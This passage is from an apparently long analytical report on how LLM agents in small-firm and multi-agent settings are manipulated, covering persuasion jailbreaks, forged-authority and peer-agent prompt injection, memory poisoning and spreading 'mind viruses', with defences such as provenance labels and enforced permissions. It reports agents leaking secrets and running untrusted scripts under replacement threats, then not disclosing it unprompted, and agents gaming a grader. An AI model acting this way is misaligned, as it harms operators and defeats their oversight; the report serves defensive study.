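| Login credentials for a "team leader" during an emergency | Agent sent them | Agent sent them |
| A customer list for a presentation | Agent sent details of 247 customers | Agent sent the list |
| Redemption of a gift card on a fake site | Agent entered made-up details, then recognised the fraud | Agent refused at once |
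| Access for a malicious app through a real Google login | Agent investigated and refused | Agent investigated and refused |

Varonis says the credentials leaked because the agent prioritized resolving the emergency over checking who sent the message. But the request for the customer list also worked, and it involved no emergency. A plausible work-related reason seems to have been enough. The "team leader" wrote from an outside Gmail account, which ordinary software could have detected by checking the address against the company's own list of addresses.

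The strict instructions required the agent to verify identity. It broke that rule, much as Replit's agent had broken Jason Lemkin's code freeze, and later acknowledged doing so. Varonis says that additional email-safety instructions "measurably reduced" compromises but gives no figures. It reports outcomes by scenario but not how many times it ran each one.

Varonis also concludes that agents are better than people at spotting technical tricks and worse at judging social ones. It tested no people, so that comparison is only an impression. The finding that the agent itself handled technical tricks better than social ones is better supported, and it matches *Agents of Chaos*, where agents refused forged addresses but handed over a mailbox.

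### How much persuasion changes a model's answer

Controlled experiments have measured the effect of persuasion, though so far mainly on models in conversation. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Some prompts applied one of seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, while matched prompts left the principle out. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

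Largely the same team followed this up with *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which covers 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). This time every request concerned a restricted substance, and persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

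| Principle | What it relies on | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, smaller agreement | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others are said to do | 57% | 76% |
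| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |

Commitment had by far the largest effect. Without it, the average gain would fall from 16 points to about 12. But the researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the effects varied considerably with how they worded each prompt. The general finding that persuasion increases compliance is more secure, because compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

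The gain was much smaller than the 39 points in the first study. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to the first study's easier request, the insult, and partly to its smaller model, which did not reason before answering. The easier request can't explain much of the difference, because compliance with the drug requests alone rose by 38 points in the first study, from 38.5 to 76.5 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025). The newer models may well be more resistant, but the prompts and substances also changed, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement is due to the models. The newer models did sometimes note in their reasoning that a user was flattering them.

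The follow-up's baseline compliance rate of 35.3 per cent does not describe dangerous requests in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100 per cent. But persuasion might add much less to a request that models almost always refuse.

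These conversations also differ from an agent's situation because the person asking was the model's only user and had to get past only the developer's rules. An outsider who emails the small firm's agent has to get past the operator's instructions as well, but can ask for something less obviously forbidden than a drug recipe, such as a customer list.

### Losses in a small shop

Project Vend tested persuasion on an agent that could lose real goods. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put a Claude agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees ordered goods and haggled with it over Slack, a workplace chat service.

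The first version of Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into numerous discount codes and got some goods free, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had given in to this sensible objection as easily as it had to the requests for discounts. Not all the losses came from persuasion. The steepest drop came from metal cubes that Claudius bought and then priced below cost, often because it had quoted a price without doing any research.

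Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but the supervisor approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop lost the revenue anyway. Anthropic thinks the shop may have improved in spite of the supervisor, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

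Claudius also still accepted unsupported claims about authority. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this and, after a further suggestion, announced that a human colleague had been elected to the post. The project's supervisors had to step in.

Outsiders did more damage in a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent, according to the Journal's account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. One reporter needed more than 140 messages to persuade the older version of Claudius to hold a free-for-all. Another journalist cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

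A version of Claudius that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervising agent resisted manipulation for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board documents suspending the supervisor's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the message on, the supervisor eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

The journalists were trying to break the system and had no reason to hold back, and Anthropic says the model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggest that a long message history may have weakened the influence of the original instructions. Because the models, tools and procedures changed together, the project can't show which change helped most. It does show that identity is only part of the problem, since the journalists were writing in their own newsroom's channel and the agents failed because they accepted a document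 as authority to change the rules.

### Defences and their costs

The copied-name attack has a fairly simple remedy. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the operator's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. Having software compare the IDs before a message reaches the model would be safer, because a program won't overlook a wrong ID when the message sounds convincing. The operator has to maintain a list of IDs for every service, and a genuine colleague writing from a new account will have to wait. Shapira and colleagues add that checking identity becomes much harder when an agent works across services without stable IDs. A verified ID shows only which account sent a message, so it does not help if a thief controls the account or if the sender is a colleague like the journalists who emptied the shop.

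Permissions enforced outside the model limit the damage when an outsider persuades the agent. Varonis recommends that the source of a task determine what data the agent can reach. In the small firm, an agent answering a supplier's email could read that supplier's orders but not the customer list, however good a reason the supplier gave for wanting it. But the agent would also have to pass unusual but legitimate requests to the bookkeeper.

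Varonis also suggests blocking emails to new addresses, or requiring a person to approve them. This could have stopped the credentials and the customer list from leaving, provided the software still treated the attacker's address as new after receiving the attacker's email. Preventing Jarvis's disclosure would have required another control, such as a filter that detects Social Security numbers in outgoing messages. Medical details are harder to filter because they have no fixed format.

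Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent the harm it can do with the permissions it still has. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped Claudius from setting prices to zero. But the supervising agent reduced discounts while increasing refunds and credits, so an operator would have to limit all three.

Agents can guard against false claims of authority, whether from a stranger or a colleague, by checking them through a second channel. That channel must be one the claim itself does not put in doubt, a requirement Doug and Mira failed to meet. For the forged board papers, the agents could have asked a named person at Andon Labs. If the small firm receives five requests a month to change bank details and each phone call takes ten minutes, following the rule takes less than an hour a month. Confirming every request this way would cause approval fatigue and remove most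 of the benefit of having an agent.

Someone who has really lost access to their accounts also needs a way back in. Doug refused the proofs of identity that the supposed operator offered, because a claimant shouldn't decide what counts as proof. But the same refusal would have shut out a real operator. The operator therefore has to choose a fallback in advance, such as a colleague who can vouch for them, though attackers can then target that colleague too.

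Carrying suspicion across sessions makes repeated attempts less profitable. Suppose an agent refuses 95 per cent of an outsider's attempts and each new session is independent of the last. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If software blocks the account after three refusals, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The real advantage of persistence may be greater, because attackers learn from refusals and reword their requests. They can also open new accounts, so blocking works best where accounts are hard to obtain.

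The agent should not control the record of past refusals. An impostor persuaded Ash to delete its memory, and Mira apparently never saved its own new policy to its memory files. An outsider could also get innocent people into a record that the agent edits, as happened when a planted rulebook led Ash to remove supposedly banned members from a chat server. Keeping the record in separate software prevents this, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A supplier whose clumsy email once triggered a refusal could remain under suspicion for months, so someone has to review the entries.

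The available remedy for agents that yield to distress is probably a fixed limit on what an outsider's complaint can achieve. Ash could have been allowed to remove a complainant's name from a post but required to refer any further demand to its operator. This limit doesn't depend on the agent judging whether the distress is real, which it can't do reliably. Whether the distress was real didn't matter in Ash's case, because the original complaint was fair. The disadvantage is that people with serious grievances must wait until the operator reads the message, perhaps after a weekend.

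## How one agent gets another to do what it should refuse

An outsider who can't persuade one agent to do something may be able to get another agent to ask for it. In the small firm, outsiders can't write to the paying agent because it has no mailbox. But the reading agent opens whatever arrives, the checking agent relies on the reading agent, and the paying agent acts on the checking agent's notes.

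### What the receiving agent sees

Suppose a thief sends a bill that gives his own account number and claims that the firm's owner has approved the change. The reading agent cannot pay anyone, so it can do little harm alone. If it accepts the claim, it enters the new number in the shared record along with the owner's supposed approval. The checking agent finds that the number differs from the one on file, but the recorded approval seems to explain why. The paying agent then receives a short note from a colleague in the usual format. The note omits that the claim of approval came from a supplier, so the paying agent lacks the fact that should have made it stop the payment.

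The reading agent took a stranger's claim as fact, and the other two agents treated a colleague's note as a finding. The paying agent has the hardest job because it must judge the request without seeing most of the evidence. It could ask where the account number came from, but the true answer, "the bill," wouldn't sound unusual.

Splitting access between agents is still sensible, because no single agent can then both read strangers' documents and make payments. But the split protects the firm only if something makes the paying agent doubt requests that began with a stranger. Otherwise the thief can still get the money by going through three agents instead of one.

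### The confused deputy

The paying agent in this example is a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of a thief who has none. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and nothing required it to check whose permission it was using.

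The usual remedy is to attach the requester's own permission to each request. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file with the user's rights, and the operating system would have denied access.

This is hard to copy with agents because the paying agent has no information about who originally made the request. The note doesn't mention the thief, and it came from the checking agent, which is allowed to request payments. Software can't easily trace the thief's role afterwards either, because the reading agent's model had the operator's instructions and the thief's claim in the same context, and nothing in its output marks which source each sentence came from.

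### Compromised peers, altered messages and group pressure

In the example, the reading agent is a compromised peer. An outsider has steered it, and it sends the harmful message itself through its normal channel.

An altered message can cause a loss even when every agent works correctly. For example, a checking agent writes the right account number to a shared record, but an intruder who can edit the record replaces the number before the paying agent reads it. A better model would not help much, because the false number looks like any other account number.

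Several peers can also pressure an agent without a security breach. They may all make the same claim, or withhold something the agent needs until it complies. The agent may comply even when it knows exactly who is asking.

### Peer requests in *The Dark Side of LLMs*

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would carry out a request from another agent after refusing the same request from a different source. The researchers gave the agents a terminal that could run any command and tried to get them to install malware that would give an attacker control of the computer.

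The command reached the agent by one of three routes. In direct prompt injection, it was in the user's message. In the document attack, it was hidden in a file that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question. In the peer attack, one agent read the poisoned file and called a second agent, which had access to the terminal.

The paper exists in two versions with very different results.

| Route | Earlier version: models that ran the malware | Current version: models that ran the malware |
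|---|---|---|
| User's message | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The list of models changed only slightly between versions, so the change in method probably explains most of the increase. In the current version, the researchers tried six malicious prompts on each model and counted it as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. A model that complied with one attempt in five would be counted as vulnerable about 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Claude 4 Sonnet refused on all three routes in the earlier version but ran the malware for a peer agent in the current one. The higher figures therefore measure vulnerability to a persistent attacker, while the lower ones are closer to the result of a single attempt. Varying the prompt mattered less on the peer route, where one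 of the six prompts worked on all 18 models.

The paper's main claim is that models which refuse a command from a user or a document will run it for a peer agent. The current version offers little support for this, because only three models refused the command from a user or a document, and only one refused it from both. In the earlier version, which offers more evidence, nine models obeyed a peer after refusing at least one of the other sources. Six of them had refused both, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about a seventh.

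One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which obeyed the user and the document but refused the peer. Seven models obeyed the peer but not the document, and two did the opposite. If the two routes were equally effective, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

### Trust or missing evidence?

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. They argue that only trust between the agents could explain the difference, because each agent's internal structure had not changed.

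But other things changed too. The receiving agent's instructions said that other agents would ask it to complete specific operations, which made obeying them part of its job. It also received the command without the document where the researchers had hidden it. Like the paying agent, it may have complied because it lacked the evidence that would have revealed the attack. A better test would keep the instructions and the request identical and change only whether the request came from a user, a document or another agent.

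The choice of defence depends on which explanation is right. If models trust their peers too much, developers could train them to be warier. If the receiving agent lacks evidence, extra wariness would mostly make it refuse legitimate requests, and sending the evidence with the message would be better.

A smaller test with three models suggests the tools matter at least as much as trust. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool for checking a network connection. The user and document attacks still worked, because the models passed extra commands to the tool along with the network address. The peer attack failed on all three models, because the receiving agent passed only the address to it. When the tool could also start other programs, the peer attack again succeeded on all three.

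Some models in the earlier version ran the user's command even after identifying it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the flaw as "capability implies permission", meaning that the agents acted because they had a tool that could carry out the request.

The researchers gave the agents almost no security instructions beyond telling them to work "efficiently and securely", because they wanted to measure the models' own resistance. An operator who gave better instructions might have seen fewer failures. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the reasons a receiving agent can go wrong still apply.

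### AE Studio's test with a secret token

AE Studio, a software company, tested newer models at an internal hackathon, and the results became public in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, which works like a password. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get it, an agent had to hand over its token and run a setup script from an untrusted source.

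In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15 per cent of the time and ran the script 24 per cent of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2 per cent and 0 per cent.

The nine models differed considerably. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, although a model that complied about 6 per cent of the time would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of doing that. Much of the leaked material came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. TechRadar links the leaks to low prices, while AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, emphasises that safeguards work differently in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek and GLM are both cheap and open-weight, so the test can't separate the effects of the two, and how the developers trained the models may matter more than either.

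The comparison also covers fewer than nine models in full. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a second-hand account, reports that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Agents took more risks under pressure. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, they ran the script in 34 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent without this threat. If the overall figure of 24 per cent is the average of these two groups, about a third of the trials included the threat, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. That estimate assumes the trials were independent, which they were not, because each model took part many times.

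Few agents told their users what they had done. Of the 43 that gave up the token, only eight said so unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 mentioned it unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. The totals of 43 and 117 must include trials beyond the 181, because 15 and 24 per cent of 181 are only about 27 and 43. An operator could discover many of these cases by asking the agent after each job whether it had shared a secret or run outside code. Asking wouldn't prevent the leak, but the operator could cancel the token sooner.

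In another 49 runs, the researchers did not explicitly mention the forum. Head Topics reports that 80 per cent of the agents opened it anyway and 59 per cent signed up. Three agents (about 6 per cent) posted the token and five (about 10 per cent) ran the script. Agents with a stalled task may therefore find such a group without anyone directing them to it.

The study does not show how much the number of peers mattered. The special forum differed from the ordinary one in both the demand made and the agents present, and one agent offering the same exchange might have obtained just as many tokens. Testing this would require keeping the demand the same and varying only the number of agents making it. The hackathon also used one task and one kind of secret, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often agents leak secrets elsewhere.

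### Group pressure without an attacker

Agents can also lead each other astray without anyone setting a trap like the forum in AE Studio's test. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had a group of agents work on mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents shared a bulletin board, private messages and a library of successful submissions. One agent found a flaw in the system that graded their answers, and cheating spread without outside encouragement. Whistleblowers among the agents later challenged it, also without outside intervention.

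This is more encouraging than AE Studio's results in one respect, because some agents in the group also objected. Their warnings would help an operator only if the operator read them, and nobody was actively monitoring the private channel the agents had for reporting problems.

*Got a Secret?* reports a similar pattern in the sharing of private information. The project simulated a discussion site with 2,533 agents, each holding about 97 sensitive facts, and ran it for 25 days. About 2,500 of some 111,000 posts and replies leaked private information. Of the replies to messages containing a leak, 12.8 per cent also leaked private information, eight times the baseline rate.

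The project calls leaking "socially contagious", but the figure doesn't prove that one leak causes another. Mental health was among the most common subjects of leaks. Two agents discussing depression may both reveal private details because of the topic, even if neither influences the other. Leak rates also varied from 2 to 16 per cent between communities, which fits either explanation. Planting leaks in randomly chosen discussions and comparing the replies with those in similar discussions would help to show which explanation is right.

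An agent's peers seem likely to influence it somewhat. In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, models complied more often when told that others had done so, and an agent in a group also sees behavior that seems to confirm such claims.

### Persuasion in debates between agents

Some systems use multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The system then usually takes the majority answer. Debate can improve accuracy because one agent may notice another's mistake.

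The benefit depends on the agents making independent mistakes and changing their minds for good reasons. Suppose three agents choose between two answers, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a simple majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose an attacker controls one of them and has it always argue for the wrong answer. The majority is right only if both honest agents are, which happens 64 per cent of the time. If the attacker's agent also talks each honest agent out of a correct answer one time in ten, the figure falls to about 52 per cent:

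(0.8 × 0.9)² ≈ 0.52

The debate made the system much less accurate than a single honest agent, which would have been right 80 per cent of the time. The attacker did not need to be very persuasive, because most of the damage came from controlling one vote in three.

A compromised agent also has an advantage in an argument because it can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Honest agents can rebut its claims only if they can check that evidence. For example, they can look up earlier payments to see whether a bill is a duplicate, but they have little except the argument to go on when judging whether a supplier seems trustworthy.

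When three agents debate a question, the system could reduce the influence of a persuasive agent by saving each agent's first answer before the debate starts. If two agents then switch to the third agent's answer without anyone producing a new fact that the system can verify, it could send the question to a person. That person would also have to review some questions that the third agent got right, so this makes more sense for a large payment than for routine work.

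### More trust, more cooperation and more exposure

Agents must share some information to work together, so an operator can't solve these problems by making them distrust everything. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off between two agents, neither of which is hostile. The custodian holds sensitive information, and the seeker needs some of it for a task.

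In one example, the seeker is planning a budget and needs only the project team's total staff cost, which the researchers call the minimum necessary information. They predicted that a custodian with low trust would give only that total, such as $50,000 a month. A custodian with default trust might add the average salary for each role, and one with high trust might hand over a list of names and salaries.

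They set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, which ranged from office work to deep-sea exploration and a Mars colony. They used four models and three software frameworks. Their main measure is the over-exposure rate:

over-exposure rate = runs that disclose more than the minimum ÷ all runs

The over-exposure rate is the share of runs in which a custodian discloses too much, calculated separately for each scenario and level of trust. Authorization drift measures how much that rate changes as trust changes. A custodian that discloses too much in 30 per cent of runs at every level of trust has a high over-exposure rate but no drift. If the rate instead rises from 0 to 60 per cent as trust increases, drift is high, and an operator could make the custodian safer by lowering its trust.

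Xu and colleagues found that higher trust improved task success and also increased exposure, though the strength of the effect varied between models and frameworks. This supports a trade-off, but the result partly follows from the experiment's design. The trust setting adjusts how readily the custodian refuses or asks for verification and how much detail it gives, and an agent set to refuse less and say more will probably disclose more. The experiment therefore provides less evidence on whether trust develops between agents over time, or whether such trust would have the same effect.

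The over-exposure rate can also overstate the danger. Under the researchers' strictest baseline, any sensitive information counts as over-exposure, even if the task requires it, and they describe the result as a conservative upper bound. The finer comparisons are limited by how few runs there were. If the runs covered every combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework, there were only about two for each, so the overall trend is much better supported than the result for any single combination.

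Whether extra trust is worthwhile depends on the cost of a leak. Suppose that raising an agent's trust increases completed tasks from 80 to 90 in every 100, with each worth $20, and increases leaks from 2 to 10. The firm gains $200 but has eight more leaks, so it comes out ahead only if a leak costs less than $25 on average. A leaked delivery date may cost less than that, but a leaked salary is unlikely to. An operator could therefore let the custodian share delivery dates freely and give salaries only as totals, instead of setting one level of trust for everything.

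### What a valid signature proves

Digital signatures are the standard defence against altered messages. The sending agent's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of the message, and the receiver's software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one digit of an account number, the check fails. An intruder who edits the shared record cannot create a valid new signature without the secret key.

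An intruder could still copy an old signed request and resend it, causing a second payment. To prevent this, the software includes a unique number in each message and rejects any message that repeats an earlier number.

A valid signature proves that a message came from whoever holds the key and hasn't been changed since it was signed, but not that the message is true or that the sender had good reasons for sending it. When the thief's bill misleads the reading agent, the agent's software signs the false note like any other, and the signature then protects the thief's account number from being altered before it reaches the bank.

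Signatures also would not have stopped the peer attack that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, because the request came from the other agent. They would not have protected AE Studio's token, because the agents had recognized that they were dealing with strangers. Signatures are still worthwhile, because without them an operator can't rely on any rule about what a particular agent may request. But they could increase overtrust by making compromised messages look more official if operators take "verified" to mean "safe".

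### Provenance labels and fixed fields

A provenance label records where a piece of information came from and stays with it as agents pass it on. In the small firm, the new account number would carry the label "supplier's bill", no matter how many agents had repeated it. A rule in the payment software could then refuse any account number whose only source is a bill. This restores part of the remedy for confused deputies, because the software can limit a request to what the person behind it has the authority to do, even when a trusted agent delivers it.

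Ordinary software has to attach the labels and enforce the rule. If a model copies the labels itself, it may drop one while summarising, or an outsider may persuade it to write a false one. Lupinacci and colleagues consider an earlier proposal to tag messages from agents insufficient by itself. The label has to identify the original source, because a tag that only identifies another agent as the source would hide the thief in this case.

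Labels also tend to spread. Nobody can tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so once the reading agent opens a bill, cautious software has to label everything that agent writes afterward as partly the supplier's. Soon nearly every note carries an outsider's label, and a rule that blocks all such notes would stop the firm from paying anyone. The rules therefore have to restrict only particular decisions, such as changing an account number.

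An operator can limit this spread by separating data from instructions in the messages between agents. The reading agent could fill in a form with fields only for the supplier's number, the amount, the due date and the bank account. The software would reject anything else, including a sentence claiming the owner's approval. The narrow network tool in Lupinacci and colleagues' smaller test worked similarly, because the receiving agent needed only an address.

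A form with fixed fields can still carry false data. The thief's account number fits the form as well as the real one, and only a comparison with the firm's own records would expose it. Forms also suit routine work better than open-ended work. An agent that passes on a customer's complaint has to include some of the customer's own words, which may contain an instruction, so the receiving agent should have no tools that could carry it out.

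### Trust scores and secrets in several parts

Some messages will still be doubtful after these checks, and a system can give each of them a trust score. The score might combine the sender's record, the original source and whether another source agrees. As with approval prompts, a check is worthwhile only if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost.

Suppose a message has a score of 0.999, meaning an estimated 99.9 per cent chance that it is sound, and a phone call to the supplier, which costs the firm $5 in staff time, would reliably expose a false message. Without a call, the expected loss is 20 cents on a $200 payment and $20 on a $20,000 payment, so the firm should call only about the larger one. A system that accepted every message above a fixed score would treat both payments the same way.

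The sender's record is the weakest part of the score. It helps identify agents that often make mistakes, but a compromised agent keeps the good record it earned before the attack. An attacker could also build a good record by sending several small, honest bills first. It is harder to raise the score for a claim's source this way, so the source should count for more when a mistake would be expensive.

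Xu and colleagues tested two defences that do not require the custodian to judge each request correctly. One adds a guardian agent to supervise disclosures, and the other divides sensitive information among agents so that no single agent can disclose all of it. Both reduced over-exposure and made it depend less on the level of trust. But a guardian that runs on the same model as the custodian may miss the same problems, as happened with the supervising agent in Anthropic's shop.

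Dividing a secret among agents has the same weakness. Suppose three agents each hold a part, any two parts reveal the secret, and an outsider has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each agent. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the outsider has about a 10 per cent chance of getting the secret. If all three run on the same model and the same message works on all of them or none, the chance is 20 per cent. Using different models would help, but the operator would have to maintain them, and legitimate requests would fail whenever two agents were unavailable.

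De Lucena recommends keeping secret keys and other sensitive data where the agent can't reach them. For AE Studio's coding agents, separate software could have held the token and used it only to connect to the pricing service. The agents would then have had no token to trade for help. They could still have run the forum's script, so they would also have needed an isolated environment.

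## How false or malicious instructions spread through a group of agents

A thief who gets one false account number past three agents has stolen one payment. He would gain far more if those agents repeated his instruction to agents he never contacted.

### Routes of spread

False instructions spread most simply when one agent forwards them to another. For example, the small firm's reading agent might accept a claim that the firm must now pay every supplier through a new clearing account, and repeat it to the checking agent. The claim keeps spreading only if each agent that receives it repeats it.

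Shared memory removes that condition. If the agent that read the claim writes it to shared memory once, every agent that later consults that memory will read it, including agents the owner adds afterward.

A shared file works in much the same way, except that someone outside the group may be able to edit it. An agent might save a link to a harmless document on Monday, then reopen it on Friday and follow whatever instructions it contains by then. On a public forum for agents, any member can post, and the readers may belong to many operators.

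*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested the file route in simulated groups of 30 people, each with an assistant. Researchers planted three malicious files with assistants that were far apart in the sharing network. The assistants then worked through about 190 tasks, writing and reading each other's files. Each run ended when the infection had reached every assistant or could spread no further, which took 51 to 55 time steps. Because a run could end either way, we can't tell from its ending how many assistants were infected. The paper treats these 12 runs as descriptive.

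### When an instruction dies out

A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics shows what determines whether an instruction keeps spreading. An agent that is spreading an instruction contacts k others. A share a of them accept it, and a share f of those pass it on. Each spreader therefore produces, on average, this many new ones:

R = k × a × f

Suppose 20 per cent of the agents contacted accept the instruction, and 40 per cent of those pass it on. If each spreader contacts 10 agents, R, the average number of new spreaders each one creates, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Starting from one spreader, an average of ten other agents accept the instruction before it dies out. If each spreader contacts 15 agents, R is 1.2 and the number of new spreaders tends to grow each round, averaging about six in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth.

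Even with R at 1.2, an instruction that starts with one spreader dies out by chance about two times in three, if each contact is independent. So an operator who plants a test instruction once and sees it disappear has learned little about whether the next one will spread.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold in another form. If an agent has probability p of turning each agent it meets into a spreader, the number of spreaders tends to grow when each spreader meets more than 1/p others. In the example, p is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the threshold is 12.5 agents.

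Agents in a large group may have few contacts. In the simulations with 30 assistants, there were between 77 and 148 pairs in which one assistant read a file that the other had written. Each writer averaged only about three to five readers over a whole run, so an instruction would keep spreading to more agents only if at least a fifth of readers passed it on. Contacts may become more numerous, however. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real-world interactions between agents will soon increase, but acknowledges considerable uncertainty about what they will look like at scale.

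The model also leaves out attacks that reach a whole population at once without spreading between agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can do this through a broadcast or a commonly distributed component, such as a plugin. If 1,000 agents install the same faulty plugin and a fifth of them follow its instructions, 200 are affected even when R is zero, and limiting contact between agents would not have protected them.

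### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. They created several, including a love of whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. To help these spread, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the seed text and kept the versions that infected the most agents.

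In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a software project. One had instructions to spread the idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end, so politely discussing it was not enough.

Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. The AI supremacy virus infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding, wrote files intended to preserve the idea and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. The most serious action reported, an attempt to reach the cloud provider's internal service, occurred in one of 20 trials.

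Instructions spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. A small firm can set this up by letting the agent that reads outside mail send messages to only one other agent. The disadvantage is that legitimate information also has to pass through that second agent.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents briefly exchanged messages, then the software wiped their conversation. Any newly infected agent then met another, for up to ten hops. The idea could survive only if the agent had written it into a file it would read at its next session.

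Some ideas lasted all ten hops but changed. A message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on the operating system and processors they ran on. It spread just as well, although little of the original ideology remained. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss later versions. The versions that changed least included instructions to copy part of the text exactly, which should make them easier for a filter to recognise.

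Papadopoulos and colleagues judge mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. That seems fair, since the researchers had to breed these messages deliberately and many still faded or failed. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, so the good results for Claude deserve some caution, but GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy virus too. The experiment provides less evidence about false statements that look like ordinary work, such as a false account number, which an agent might repeat even if it rejects a manifesto about AI supremacy.

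### How stored memory breaks the model

An agent that saves an instruction can pass it on again later. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that an agent receives an instruction, perhaps passes it on, and then plays no further part.

If an agent contacts ten others per session, with the same rates as before, R is 0.8 when the agent forgets the instruction after one session. If it keeps the instruction for two sessions and contacts ten new agents in each, k becomes 20 and R becomes 1.6. The instruction then keeps spreading instead of dying out, even though each agent is no more likely to accept it.

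Agents seem to save malicious instructions readily. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports tests of 16 scenarios in which the attack arrived by email or calendar invitation. On average, agents stored the malicious text in 98 per cent of cases, and the attack activated in 60 per cent. The lowest activation rate for any combination of agent and model was 28 per cent.

Even a note that rarely affects the agent can become dangerous if it stays in memory. If it influences the agent in one session out of ten, it has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 sessions. An operator who watches the agent for a day after an attack will probably see nothing and may conclude that the attack failed.

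Removing the instruction is also difficult, because an agent may pick it up again from another agent's files. If ten agents have each saved a copy and the operator has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35 per cent. It would help to stop all the agents, search their memories and shared files together, and only then restart them. For the small firm, this would mean a day without automatic payments, which is less harmful than sending money to a thief again.

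### Eight simulated towns

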